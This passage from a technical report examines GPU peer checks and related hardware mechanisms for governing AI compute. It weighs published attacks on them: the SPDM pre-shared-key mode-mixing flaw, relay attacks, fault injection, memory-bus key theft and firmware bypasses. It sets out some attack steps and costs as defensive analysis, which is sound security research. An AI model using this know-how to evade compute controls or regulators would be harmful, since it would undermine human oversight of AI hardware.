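The GSP is the best candidate to enforce this refusal on existing GPUs. It manages the GPU's resources, and Petrie and Aarne quote a description of it as having full access to the GPU, including the memory controllers. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the GSP. Until the BMC passed the check, the GSP could reject every command except the few needed for the check and for updates.

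The GSP would also need to interrupt jobs that are already running. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's CUDA software, which runs programs on the GPU, communicates with the kernel driver mainly when a program starts or cleans up. In between, it appears to submit work without going through that driver. If the GSP checked the peer only when a program set up its work queues, an owner could set them up once and run the program for weeks. Petrie warns of the same problem with licences and suggests tying the check to an operation that happens often and is hard to disable. If the check failed, the GSP could lower the clock speed or suspend existing queues.

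The GSP also has no known direct connection to the BMC. According to Gu and colleagues, it communicates only with the kernel driver. The driver could carry messages between the GSP and the BMC, and the signatures would prevent it from changing them. But the owner controls the driver and could use it to relay the GSP's requests to a BMC elsewhere.

A check in the GSP would probably be enough to stop most companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that commercial actors would look for weak secure boot or bugs in licence-checking code rather than attack the hardware. Signed firmware addresses weak secure boot, but bugs are harder to rule out because the GSP has many other jobs. The security experts interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) often favoured a part of the chip used only for security, which would be simpler to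 protect.

#### The Foundation Security Processor

The FSP is closer to what those experts wanted, since Linux kernel documentation describes it as a dedicated security processor. If the FSP refused to start the GSP, the GPU would be useless.

The FSP already exchanges messages in MCTP, a format that management controllers also use, although the documented messages come from the driver. Wang (2026) proposes an addition to the kernel documentation that describes a protocol for reading the GPU's settings from the FSP, such as whether virtual machines can share the GPU. "Peer required" could become another setting, as long as the owner could not turn it off.

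A check that runs only at boot would not detect an owner who later disconnected the BMC and left the GPU running for months. No public source establishes whether the FSP can stop a GPU that is already running, so it would be sensible for the FSP to reject any GSP firmware that lacks the peer check, and for the GSP to run the check and renew it.

#### The external root of trust

The eRoT has the best existing connection to the BMC. It can also prevent the GPU from starting, according to an NVIDIA product brief that Petrie quotes.

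GPUs can start on boards without an eRoT, so an owner might be able to remove the chip (Microchip's CEC1736, according to Gu and colleagues) and let the GPU read the flash memory directly. To prevent this, the GPU would have to require a signed message from the eRoT, which amounts to a second peer check. The eRoT is more useful for relaying the GPU's requests to the BMC without involving the driver.

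#### Logic across the chip

The alternative to one well-protected processor is thousands of small circuits, each of which has to be satisfied separately. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each security block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or sending data in the right direction. A block works as follows:

1. It starts with an allowance of zero, so its part of the chip does nothing.
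2. It generates a nonce, which the owner sends to the authorizer, such as a regulator.
3. The authorizer signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and raises its allowance.
5. It subtracts one for each operation and stops when the allowance reaches zero.

An attacker who disabled a few blocks would gain little, because the others would still cause errors in the computation. The blocks store only a public key, so they contain no secret to steal. The design also includes variants that use different cryptography, and one that uses no cryptography, in case an attacker finds a flaw in the main version.

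These blocks are too simple to process a long certificate chain or store a list of approved firmware, but they could still check a BMC by verifying two signatures. The first would be the regulator's signature, certifying a BMC key that depends on approved firmware. The second would be the BMC's signature on the block's nonce, made with that key.

If each GPU had 1,000 blocks, the BMC would have to produce 8,000 signatures for eight GPUs at every renewal. A central processor could instead verify the BMC once and unlock every block, but then an attacker would only have to defeat that processor.

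### Which peer to require

The BMC, network card and DPU differ in how they reach the GPU and how much the owner needs them. The comparison below uses the layout of the DGX B300 and assumes that each GPU checks only its nearest network card.

| Peer | Path to the GPU | What the owner loses without it | GPUs affected if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Management connection, through the HMC | Remote management and power control | 8 |
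| Network card | Direct PCIe connection | Fast links to other servers | 1 |
| DPU | PCIe, probably through a CPU | Its handling of storage and management traffic | Up to 8 |

An owner could do without an approved BMC fairly easily, because the GPUs would compute just as fast with a different one or with a simple controller that kept the power and cooling running. The peer check would therefore be almost the only reason to keep the approved BMC. Because the HMC moves with the GPU tray, it would also have to forward the GPU's messages to the BMC instead of answering them itself.

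A network card is harder to give up because large training runs depend on it, but the owner could use any fast card, approved or not. Petrie and Aarne mention that Amazon fits its own network cards in NVL72 systems, NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. A peer check would have to either approve Amazon's cards or stop Amazon from using them. Using the network card as the peer would also limit the effect of a failure, because the B300 has one card for each GPU, so a failed card would restrict one GPU instead of all eight.

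A DPU is the weakest choice of required peer for most purposes. An owner could replace it with an ordinary network card and move its other work to the CPUs, and its path to the GPU probably runs through a part of the server that the owner controls. But a DPU would make sense for a rule about data entering or leaving the cluster.

An approved BMC is the best peer to require if the rule is meant to keep GPUs in their original server, and an approved network card is best if it is meant to limit training across many servers. A GPU could require both. An owner would then have to defeat two checks, but twice as many parts could stop the GPU by failing.

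### The closest published designs

Four published ideas overlap with a peer check. Each solves a problem that the check leaves open, and some would work well alongside it.

#### Encrypted cluster formation

Petrie and Aarne propose a way for AI chips to communicate only with approved devices. Each chip has a guarantee processor, the small auditable processor that enforces the rules, which controls the encryption of data leaving the chip. Forming a cluster takes seven steps:

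1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor makes a list of the devices it will send data to.
3. It looks up their public keys in a local table, or requests the keys and permission from an outside authority.
4. It generates a random session key to encrypt its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved device's public key and sends it to them.
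6. The receiving devices decrypt the session key and can check that they have permission to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

An attacker who can change the yes-or-no result of a peer check gets a fully working GPU. Encryption is harder to bypass because an unapproved device without the key receives only unreadable data. The protocol also shows which chips are working together, but a GPU's check of its BMC doesn't show whether the GPU is part of a cluster of 64 GPUs or 64,000.

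Chips often send the same data to many other chips, so each sender uses one session key for all its destinations. An attacker who compromised one chip could therefore read or fake the data from every chip that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a record of what they have sent, which would expose faked data.

By one estimate, encrypting all of an H100's PCIe traffic would take computation equal to about 0.5% of the chip's capacity, and encrypting all its NVLink traffic about 3%. Dedicated hardware could handle the encryption.

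Encrypted cluster formation assumes that the owner cannot separate the guarantee processor from the GPU. If the guarantee processor were in a network card, a peer check could help by making the GPU refuse to work without that card.

#### A shared enclosure

A tamper-proof enclosure is another way to keep the two together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in the same enclosure as its guarantee processor. Opening the enclosure would erase the secrets on both chips and could trigger fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), proposes that all instructions pass through the guarantee processor before the AI chip can load them, so the owner could not run anything on the chip without that processor.

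An enclosure protects the wires between the devices, which a peer check leaves exposed, but it makes repairs difficult. With a peer check, a technician could replace a broken BMC with another of an approved type, whereas opening a sealed enclosure might destroy the GPU. The enclosure would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each B200, according to Petrie and Aarne.

#### Embedded off-switches

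An off-switch, like any licence, establishes that the chip has permission to run, but not which BMC or network card is attached. Relaying the authorization is harmless because the authorizer is expected to be remote. A peer check has to establish which device is attached, so an answer relayed from a distant BMC defeats its purpose.

The off-switch responds more slowly than a peer check with heartbeats could. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure would not stop honest owners' chips, but a chip could then keep working for days after the authorizer stopped issuing licences. A peer check could respond to a missing BMC within minutes because the BMC is in the same server.

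The two could be combined. The off-switch would give a regulator the final decision over whether the chip runs, and the peer check would confirm that any monitoring device was still attached.

#### Chips that check other chips

The suggestion by Baker and colleagues most resembles a peer check. They consider a state that agrees to have its AI chips log their work, then adds unmodified chips to the same cluster. Those chips could exchange data without logging it, and a malicious CPU could give unlogged instructions to a compliant chip.

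Each compliant chip could require the others in its cluster to present a certificate, signed by the body that verifies the agreement, showing that they were running the required logging software. The chips could then use encryption or occasional challenges to make sure that nobody had swapped one of them. Alternatively, the cluster's main CPU could list every chip in its records, so that inspectors would notice any additions.

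Having GPUs check each other would detect unapproved GPUs, which a check on the BMC would miss. One manufacturer could also build both sides of the check into the same product, since both devices would be AI chips. But if the GPUs checked only each other, an owner could still move a whole group of compliant GPUs away from the BMC or network card that was supposed to monitor them.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions that would also limit the size of a cluster. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles a group of chips that can communicate at high speed only with one another. With an "adjustable cap", each chip verifies another chip's identity before exchanging data with it, and limits how many chips it will communicate with. Only a trusted body such as a regulator could raise the cap.

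Both versions are vulnerable to a few compromised chips. An owner could train copies of a model in separate clusters and use the compromised chips to pass the combined updates between clusters. A peer check on every GPU would not have this weakness, since compromising one GPU would not disable the check on the others.

Fixed sets also make repairs harder, which matters because AI chips in large clusters fail regularly. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether there is a secure way to change which chips belong to a set. A GPU paired with one particular BMC would have the same problem, but a GPU that accepted any BMC of an approved type would not.

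## What protocol analysis proves and where authentication falls short

A peer check fails if an unapproved device can complete the SPDM exchange without a genuine key. Researchers can look for such flaws with formal analysis. They describe the protocol as mathematical rules, and software searches every way it could run, including with an attacker interfering. The software either proves that a property always holds or finds an attack, though on a large protocol it may never finish.

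In *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023), Cremers, Dax and Naska used a program called Tamarin to carry out the first formal analysis of the protocol, covering version 1.2.1. Until then, the only public security analysis of SPDM was a three-page section of a DMTF white paper.

### Separate proofs for each mode

SPDM devices can open a session using certificate chains, stored public keys or a pre-shared key. Cremers and colleagues modeled each of these three modes and built a fourth model for challenges and measurements.

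The attacker in these models can read, drop, change or insert any message on the network. An owner who taps the wiring between a GPU and a BMC has the same powers. In certificate mode, the attacker can also get the certificate authority to certify the attacker's own key under an honest device's name. The attacker cannot break the cryptography or extract an honest device's private key.

The main property for a peer check is mutual authentication. Slightly simplified, it is:

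Finished(A, key of B, secret, transcript) at time i ⇒ TookPart(B, key of A, secret, transcript) at some time t < i

If the GPU finishes a session using an honest BMC's key, the holder of that key must already have taken part in the opposite role, with the same messages and session secret. Cremers and colleagues proved this for certificate and public-key modes, and a similar property for pre-shared-key mode. They also proved that signed measurements reach the requester exactly as the responder sent them. Each proof took Tamarin between 3 seconds and about 4 minutes, after six or seven person-months of modelling.

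Two results affect the design of a peer check. DMTF recommends sending a CHALLENGE before requesting measurements, but the measurement proof does not depend on that step. A GPU in route B could therefore skip the challenge and save the BMC a signature. In route A, the GPU must require mutual authentication. Without it, Tamarin found a run in which the GPU completed the exchange with an attacker, who then knew the session secret.

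The models also omit certificate chains and vendor-defined messages. Instead of a chain, they have one authority that certifies each device directly. A manufacturer might use vendor-defined messages to give a GPU in route A the BMC's measurements. Cremers and colleagues warn that these messages could undermine the protocol if they reused its secrets, and recommend sending them as ordinary data inside a session.

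### The attack that combined two modes

Tamarin could not process all the modes in one model, so the 2023 proofs could not rule out attacks that mix messages from different modes. In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024), the same researchers modeled the main modes of SPDM 1.2 together, and Tamarin found an attack that defeats authentication in pre-shared-key mode. The researchers then carried it out against libspdm, DMTF's open-source sample implementation, which manufacturers can build into their firmware.

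In route A, where the GPU is the responder, the attack would work as follows:

1. The attacker's device sends KEY_EXCHANGE with its own temporary key. The GPU replies and asks for mutual authentication.
2. The attacker should now send FINISH with a genuine BMC's signature. Instead, it sends PSK_FINISH, the closing message of pre-shared-key mode, which contains an authentication code but no signature.
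3. The attacker can compute this code from the session keys, which it knows because it took part in the key exchange. It does not need the pre-shared key.
4. A vulnerable GPU accepts the code and opens the session.

Certificate mode requires proof of possession of a BMC's private key, and pre-shared-key mode requires proof of possession of a pre-shared key. By mixing the two modes, the attacker avoids both proofs.

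NVD's *CVE-2023-31127 Detail* (May 2023), the US government's record of the flaw, describes the same combination of messages. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023), a responder is vulnerable only if it requires mutual authentication and supports both certificate sessions and pre-shared-key sessions that end with PSK_FINISH. Requesters are not affected, so the flaw could not make a GPU in route B, which is a requester, accept a fake BMC. A BMC that tried to identify its GPUs might accept a fake GPU, but this would not unlock a real one.

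#### Which versions have the fix

The fix is to check that each session ends in the mode in which it began. DMTF added this requirement to the instructions for both closing messages in SPDM 1.3.0, which was first published a month after the flaw became public. The 2024 analysis proves that SPDM 1.2 with this fix provides authentication across its main modes and that no attacks mixing those modes remain.

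The records differ slightly on which libspdm versions are affected. NVD lists versions before 2.3.1, but *CVE-2023-31127* in OSV, an open database of software flaws, lists 2.3.1 as affected and 2.3.2 as fixed. OpenCVE also gives 2.3.2 as the patched version and notes that DMTF no longer maintains the older branches. A manufacturer still using an older branch would have to upgrade or write its own patch.

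Sources also disagree over whether the standard was at fault. OpenCVE reports that it was not, and OSV explains that a mismatch between the session hashes should have exposed the attack. But the 2024 analysis found the attack in a model of the standard, and DMTF added the missing check. DMTF's October 2025 update to version 1.2 still omits the check from the instructions for the two closing messages. A manufacturer could follow those instructions and leave it out, so a regulator should require version 1.3 or later, or specify the check by name.

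It is not publicly known which deployed devices have the fix. NVIDIA's driver is a requester, so the flaw does not affect it. The responder in an H100 is closed firmware, and NVIDIA has not documented whether it supports pre-shared keys. NVIDIA's network cards list no key exchange, so in their standard form they cannot have this flaw. An evaluator could test a GPU by sending KEY_EXCHANGE and then PSK_FINISH with a correctly computed code. The GPU should refuse to open the session.

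Even a device that follows a proven design would need that test, because the proof covers the protocol and not the manufacturer's code. The proof is also for SPDM 1.2 and doesn't cover the event notices in version 1.3 or the post-quantum algorithms in version 1.4.

### Replay and relay

A fresh nonce prevents replay because the BMC's signature covers it, so a recorded answer to yesterday's nonce does not match today's.

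In pre-shared-key mode, SPDM makes the responder's nonce optional because some simple devices cannot generate one. Cremers and colleagues explain that without this nonce, protection against replay depends on the session number, to which each device contributes only two bytes, or 65,536 possible values. An attacker could wait for a number to repeat and replay the old opening messages. If the attacker also had the old session key, they could impersonate the requester indefinitely. A GPU in route A is the responder, so it should always supply a nonce.

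SPDM also allows a counter in place of a random nonce in this mode, as long as the counter never resets. Cremers and colleagues point out that a device may lose its counter when it restarts. An owner can restart a GPU at will, so random nonces would be safer.

In a relay attack, a genuine BMC in another building signs the GPU's new nonce, so the attack uses no old messages. The certificate is valid and the two devices have identical transcripts. The mutual authentication property proved above still holds because the genuine BMC did take part, but it does not establish where the BMC was.

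This problem predates SPDM. The mathematician John Conway described how a novice could play two chess grandmasters by post and do respectably against both by relaying each one's moves to the other. In 1987, Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio applied the idea to electronic identification, describing an attack now known as mafia fraud.

*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) described the version closest to a peer check and named it the cuckoo attack. A user wants to know whether their computer is running safe software, so they ask its TPM, a security chip that can sign measurements. Malware on the computer forwards the request to a different TPM that the attacker controls. The user receives a valid signature from a genuine TPM and wrongly concludes that it came from their own computer.

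One of Parno's remedies is to label the computer's case with a code that identifies its TPM. This works because the user is honest and can see the case. In a peer check, the person beside the server is the attacker, and the GPU cannot read the label. A visiting inspector could read it.

#### One peer for a whole data centre

Relaying could take very little of a BMC's time. If a BMC needs 10 milliseconds to make a signature, and each GPU renews its check once an hour with one signature, the BMC could serve 360,000 GPUs. The eight GPUs in its own server would take up only 0.08 seconds of its time each hour.

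More frequent checks are of limited help, because the same BMC could still serve 6,000 GPUs that renewed every minute. These figures ignore network delays and the BMC's other work, but even a BMC a hundred times slower could serve 3,600 GPUs that renewed hourly.

#### A genuine peer with nothing to do

An owner may not even need a distant BMC. They could leave the approved one in its server just to pass the check, and manage the GPUs with a different controller.

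How much a relay matters therefore depends on the rule. If the GPU sends its own activity log to the BMC inside an encrypted session, a distant BMC receives the same log as a nearby one, and the relay cannot change it. But if the BMC is supposed to measure the server's power use with its own sensors, a distant BMC would measure the wrong server.

### Possible replies to relay

#### Pairing by a fused identifier

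With pairing, each GPU accepts only one BMC, so a single BMC can no longer answer challenges from a whole hall of GPUs. An owner with 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would have to keep all 12,500 original BMCs running. But the owner already has those BMCs, and could move a GPU tray to another building and relay its challenges back to its original BMC.

The GPU should identify the BMC by its public key instead of a serial number. Cremers and colleagues note that SPDM authenticates keys but cannot check that a hardware identifier belongs to a particular key. The GPU should also use the BMC's permanent device key, because a firmware update would change an alias key and break the pairing.

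The chip may not have enough spare fuses to store this identifier, since a SHA-384 hash of the key takes 384 bits. The GPU could instead keep a signed pairing record in ordinary memory and use its fuses to store the lowest version of the record it will accept. Each replacement BMC would then need a new record and use up one fuse bit, and the owner could not restore the old pairing.

Repairs would still be slow, because a technician could not use a spare BMC until the regulator or manufacturer had signed a record for each of the eight GPUs. If 2% of the 12,500 BMCs failed in a year, the regulator or manufacturer would have to sign 2,000 new records for the 250 replacements.

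#### Quotas for each peer

Under a quota, a GPU accepts any approved BMC, but the BMC's firmware limits how many GPUs it serves. SPDM already lets a responder refuse a new session when it has reached its maximum. In route B, a BMC with a maximum of eight sessions could serve only eight GPUs at once if each GPU had to keep its session open. The BMC would not need to identify the individual GPUs. The GPUs' grace periods would have to be short, or an owner could rotate many GPUs through the eight session slots.

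Quotas make repairs much easier than pairing does, because any approved BMC can serve as a spare without new paperwork. But an owner could also buy extra BMCs, and each would unlock eight more GPUs, wherever they were. An owner who extracted a BMC's private key could also ignore the quota by using copies of the key to sign any number of answers.

A regulator that issues licences could look for copied keys by having each GPU include its BMC's identity in a signed licence request. If the same BMC identity appeared in requests from hundreds of GPUs, that would suggest its key had been copied. This check requires regular contact with the regulator, and an honest owner who moved a BMC between servers might have to explain why.

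#### Timing limits

Rejecting late answers would not reliably stop relays, because the delay a relay adds is hard to distinguish from the slow, irregular timing of signatures. If the signing time varies by 1 millisecond, the GPU has to accept answers that arrive 1 millisecond late, and in that time a signal can travel through 100 kilometres of optical fibre and back. An owner might gain more time by relaying to a newer BMC that signs faster.

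Brands and Chaum (1993), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, proposed leaving slow signatures out of the timing. The verifier sends a series of random bits and times the other device's answers, which it gives immediately after a very simple calculation. A separate, untimed signature proves that the genuine device gave those answers.

If a GPU allowed 1 microsecond of extra delay, the peer could be up to about 100 metres away by cable. This limit would prevent an owner from relaying messages between cities, but not between racks in the same hall. To exclude a peer 2 metres further away, the GPU would have to detect an extra delay of about 20 nanoseconds, but the delay from a GPU through the HMC to the BMC probably varies by much more than that. A network card with a direct PCIe connection would be a better candidate for this timing check.

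SPDM has no such exchange, so both devices would probably need new circuits. Any approved spare with those circuits could replace a broken peer, but a change in wiring or a busy connection might make a legitimate server fail the check.

#### A secret shared at assembly

A manufacturer could instead pair a GPU and its BMC with a pre-shared key when it assembles the server. This method suits simple chips that cannot process certificates. DMTF recommends a secret of at least 256 bits. As with pairing by public key, the right BMC can still answer from far away.

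DMTF describes how a responder can derive the shared secret from its own fused secret and a public value that the requester sends, so the GPU does not need to store a separate secret for every BMC it might have. In route A, a replacement BMC would come with a new public value and the matching secret. But the old public value would still produce the old secret, so the GPU would also need a record of which values were no longer valid.

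Repairs would be harder than with public-key pairing because someone would have to deliver eight secrets safely to each replacement BMC. Sharing one secret across all servers would simplify repairs, but a single leak would then defeat the check on every server.

The GPU also could not freely combine this method with the ordinary check. DMTF warns that the device that opens a pre-shared-key session may not be the one that signed earlier measurements. An owner could have a genuine BMC sign the measurements, then have a different device that holds the secret open the session. In route B, the GPU could avoid this by requesting a summary hash of the BMC's firmware in the reply that opens the session, because the reply's authentication code covers that hash.

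#### Necessary work through the peer

The other approaches are meant to establish which peer answered or where it is. A GPU could instead depend on the peer for work it constantly needs. For example, the GPU could encrypt all the data it sends to other servers so that only an approved network card could forward it.

An hourly check might involve 10 kilobytes of messages, which an owner could relay over almost any connection. A network card running at 800 gigabits per second can carry 360 terabytes in an hour. An owner would need an equally fast link to relay that traffic to a genuine card elsewhere, and the traffic would still pass through that card, which could enforce its limit. One card would not have the capacity to serve a whole hall.

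This also deals with the peer that has nothing to do, as long as the GPU has no other way to send the data, such as sending it unencrypted through the CPU to another network card. Jobs that fit inside one server would still escape the limit.

It is less useful with a BMC because a BMC's messages are small. The GPU could accept power and cooling commands only from the BMC, inside their session, but an owner could relay those commands too. The distant BMC would then control the GPU, though perhaps without accurate information about the GPU's surroundings.

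A broken card would cut its GPU off from other servers until someone replaced the card. Any approved card could serve as a spare, but the owner could not substitute an ordinary one.

#### Combining the replies

The table compares the replies for an eight-GPU server, using the 10-millisecond signature and hourly renewals from the earlier example. The last row assumes one network card per GPU.

| Reply | GPUs that one genuine peer could serve | Limit on distance | Suitable spare |
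|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360,000 | None | Any approved peer |
| Pairing | 8 | None | One with new signed records |
| Quota of eight | 8 | None | Any approved peer |
| Timing limit of 1 microsecond | Up to 360,000 | About 100 metres | An approved peer with timing circuits |
| Secret shared at assembly | 8 | None | One with a new secret for each GPU |
| Necessary network traffic | About 1 at full speed | Speed of the owner's link | Any approved network card |

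Routing traffic through an approved network card is probably the best way to limit training across many servers, because a relay then gains the owner little. For keeping GPUs in their original servers, pairing is stronger than a quota, because an owner cannot get around pairing by buying more BMCs. A timing limit would add some protection against moving the GPUs to another site.

None of these would reliably stop an owner from moving a GPU tray to the next rack and running a long cable back to its BMC. Preventing that would take either an inspector who checks the wiring or an enclosure that the owner cannot open without being detected.

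## What attacks on real hardware show

A peer check assumes that the peer runs only approved firmware, that its private key stays secret, and that a regulator can withdraw approval if either fails. Attacks on real servers cast doubt on all three.

No GPU peer check exists to attack, so the evidence comes from related devices, mainly the security processors in AMD's server CPUs, the memory of Intel servers, and BMCs from the server maker Supermicro. The costs below are only a rough guide, because a BMC or GPU built for a peer check might be easier or harder to attack.

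### Getting past secure boot

Fault injection briefly disturbs a chip, for example by lowering its supply voltage, to make it commit an error. If the chip is checking a firmware signature at that moment, it may accept firmware it should reject. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) demonstrates this on three generations of AMD's EPYC server CPUs. The attack targets a small security processor inside the CPU that checks firmware and signs attestation reports, much as the FSP and GSP do in an H100.

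The attack needed physical access and about $42 of equipment. Preparing one server took under four hours, and the attack then ran automatically. Only about one attempt in 500 to 800 succeeded, but each took a few seconds, so success took an average of 13.5 minutes on the oldest CPU tested and 46.5 minutes on the newest. The security processor then ran the attacker's firmware, and its attestation reports still passed verification.

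An owner could try fault injection on either side of a peer check. On the GPU, it might let them load firmware that leaves out the check. They would have to attack every GPU, and probably repeat the attack at every restart. If each GPU took four hours to prepare, 100,000 GPUs would take one person about 200 years of full-time work. On a BMC, a single success might be enough, because the owner could extract its key and use it elsewhere.

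Chip designers can make fault injection harder. Buhren and Krachenfels suggest boot code that repeats important checks, and they cite an NVIDIA patent for a circuit that detects sudden voltage changes. The patent does not show that any NVIDIA GPU has this circuit. Buhren and Krachenfels also warn that some voltage changes might escape detection, and that attackers can cause faults with electromagnetic pulses instead.

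Manufacturers can sometimes respond with a firmware update. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes how an attacker with physical access could run code on the security processor in several generations of EPYC CPUs. AMD released updates even though its threat model excludes physical attacks. But an owner who wants to evade a peer check has no reason to install such an update unless the GPU rejects older firmware.

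### Flaws in BMC firmware

An owner may be able to change a BMC's firmware without touching the hardware. Supermicro's BMCs check the manufacturer's signature before they install an update, but NVIDIA researchers found a way around the check. Supermicro tried to fix the flaw in January 2025, but *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) showed that the fix did not work and described a similar flaw in another Supermicro board. Supermicro patched both, but *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Binarly got around those patches too. A third round of patches, released in January 2026, fixed the flaws.

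The attacks required administrator access to the BMC, which a server's owner already has but an outsider would first have to get. They gave the attacker control of the BMC that survived a restart.

Attestation might still expose the altered firmware, because measuring firmware at boot is separate from checking its signature during installation. Whether it does depends on how much of the firmware the root of trust measures. On one board, Ivanov found that the BMC verified only its boot loader at startup, not the operating system kernel that ran afterwards. A BMC whose measurements had the same gap could run an altered kernel and still report an approved hash. NVIDIA's external root of trust measures the contents of the BMC's flash memory, so it would probably report the change.

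Measurements help less when the approved firmware has a flaw that lets an attacker take it over after boot. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities in American Megatrends' widely used BMC firmware, which lacked several standard defences. NVIDIA's researchers developed nine working exploits, including one that let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. A regulator would therefore have to examine the quality of a peer's firmware before approving its hash, and withdraw approval when someone found a serious flaw.

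### Stealing attestation keys

In *TEE.fail*, first disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a recording device on the connection between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. They built the device from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

The servers' memory encryption let the researchers recognise repeated values and work out secret keys. The attack required physical access and control of the operating system, both of which an owner has. The researchers extracted a key that an Intel server uses to certify attestation reports, even though the server had all its security updates. They could then sign false reports without using Intel's protections.

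#### What this meant for GPUs

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's confidential computing check while running the workload without protection, by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They did not report extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU.

This was possible because the CPU and GPU supply separate evidence. In Intel's verification service, for example, software collects evidence from both the protected virtual machine and the GPU driver, and NVIDIA's online service checks the GPU's part. The customer relies on the CPU's attestation to establish that this software can be trusted. Once the researchers could forge that attestation, they could attach a genuine GPU report from elsewhere. The report still proved that a genuine GPU had signed it, but not that the customer's work was running on that GPU. Standard attestation for protected virtual machines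 also doesn't show where a machine is located, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out, and this is the same weakness that makes relays possible.

In a peer check that uses certificates, the GPU only verifies signatures, so stealing the GPU's own key would not help an owner pass the check. Stealing the peer's key would be more useful because it could let an ordinary computer pose as an approved BMC.

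A BMC that handled its key in a separate memory chip might be vulnerable to a similar attack. A key that never leaves a root-of-trust chip would be safe from an attack on external memory, though perhaps not from fault injection.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both treat memory bus interposition as out of scope, and AMD plans no mitigation. That position is reasonable when customers trust the data centre to keep intruders out. But a regulator relying on a peer check would need components whose makers promise protection against the data centre's owner.

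#### Extraction by software alone

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan CPUs, so an owner might not need to open the server to carry out such an attack.

AMD had tried to limit the damage from a stolen key by deriving each key from the firmware's version number. Slightly simplified, for one layer of firmware with version number v between 0 and 255:

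secret(v) = root secret, hashed 255 − v times

Firmware version v receives only secret(v), which it can hash again to get the secrets for older versions. It cannot reverse the hash to get the secrets for newer versions, so a key stolen through an old, flawed release should be useless for impersonating a patched one.

Shen and Qin got around this by recovering the root secret. They first ran their own code on the security processor by using a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. This code could not read the fuses that held the root secret, but it could write to them, which was enough to work out the secret. They could then forge reports for any firmware version.

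AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* explains that firmware has blocked the first step since 2021, but an owner can reinstall older firmware because the chip's permanent boot code has no rollback protection. AMD told the researchers that the second step needed no action because it depended on the first.

Shen and Qin, like Buhren and Krachenfels, suggest deriving keys from a hash of the firmware, as DICE does, so that malicious firmware could not get a newer version's key by claiming that version's number. DICE would still fail if an attacker obtained the device secret. The attack also implies that GPU designers would need to protect the fuses a peer check relies on from later changes as well as from reading.

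Fabricked, another software attack on EPYC CPUs, can also forge attestation reports. It needs no physical access and succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.

### From one device to thousands

Petrie and Aarne want hardware that is at least resistant to invasive attacks and secure against non-invasive ones, because non-invasive attacks can scale to many devices. The table compares four of the attacks by what an owner would have to repeat to control many devices.

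| Attack | Access needed | Special equipment | Work for each further device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection (Buhren and Krachenfels) | Physical | About $42 | Install and adjust the equipment |
| Memory recording (Chuang and colleagues) | Physical, and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Connect the device and extract a key |
| Root secret extraction (Shen and Qin) | Control of stored firmware | None | Run the same software |
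| Altered BMC firmware (Ivanov) | BMC administrator | None | Install the same file on the same model |

Later attackers also need much less skill than the first, because Shen and Qin released their source code and Binarly released firmware images that demonstrate the Supermicro flaws.

Ordinary security ratings can understate this danger. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025), a database entry for one of the Supermicro flaws, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates the attack as not automatable. But an owner has the administrator password for every BMC in the building and could probably install the altered firmware on all of them with normal update tools.

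#### One stolen key

Even if a physical attack is slow, a key extracted that way can be reused in software on many machines. Buhren and Krachenfels note that an attacker could buy an AMD CPU solely to extract its key, then use the key against servers elsewhere. If GPUs accepted any BMC of an approved type, an owner could extract the key from one second-hand BMC and copy it into a program on every server. All 100,000 GPUs would then accept that program as an approved BMC.

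With pairing, each stolen key would work for only the eight GPUs in one server, so the owner would need 12,500 keys. Stealing them at four hours each would take 50,000 hours of work, which is about five years for five trusted employees at a company or about three months for a state with 100 specialists.

Researchers have recommended similar restrictions for confidential computing. WireTap, an attack on older Intel servers, obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers advised networks not to let just anyone join as a trusted member. Chuang and colleagues suggest letting users list specific CPUs they trust because those CPUs are in physically secure places. Pairing applies the same idea to BMCs, but it protects less against a software attack that an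 owner can run on all 12,500 BMCs.

### Revoking a compromised peer

A stolen key can be revoked only after someone discovers the theft. An owner who has stolen a key from their own BMC will not report it, and signatures made with that key look exactly like genuine ones. A regulator might notice the same BMC identity appearing in licence requests from hundreds of GPUs, but pairing would remove that clue because each key would be used with only its usual eight GPUs.

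When researchers discover a flaw first, the public may not hear about it for months. Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack to AMD on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. Verifiers can also be slow to act once a flaw is public. After two attacks on Intel's protections in 2022, vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months, according to a timeline by the security website Unmitigated Risk.

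The GPU must then receive this information, but no published design appears to cover that step. In an isolated data centre, the GPU's owner would have to supply the information.

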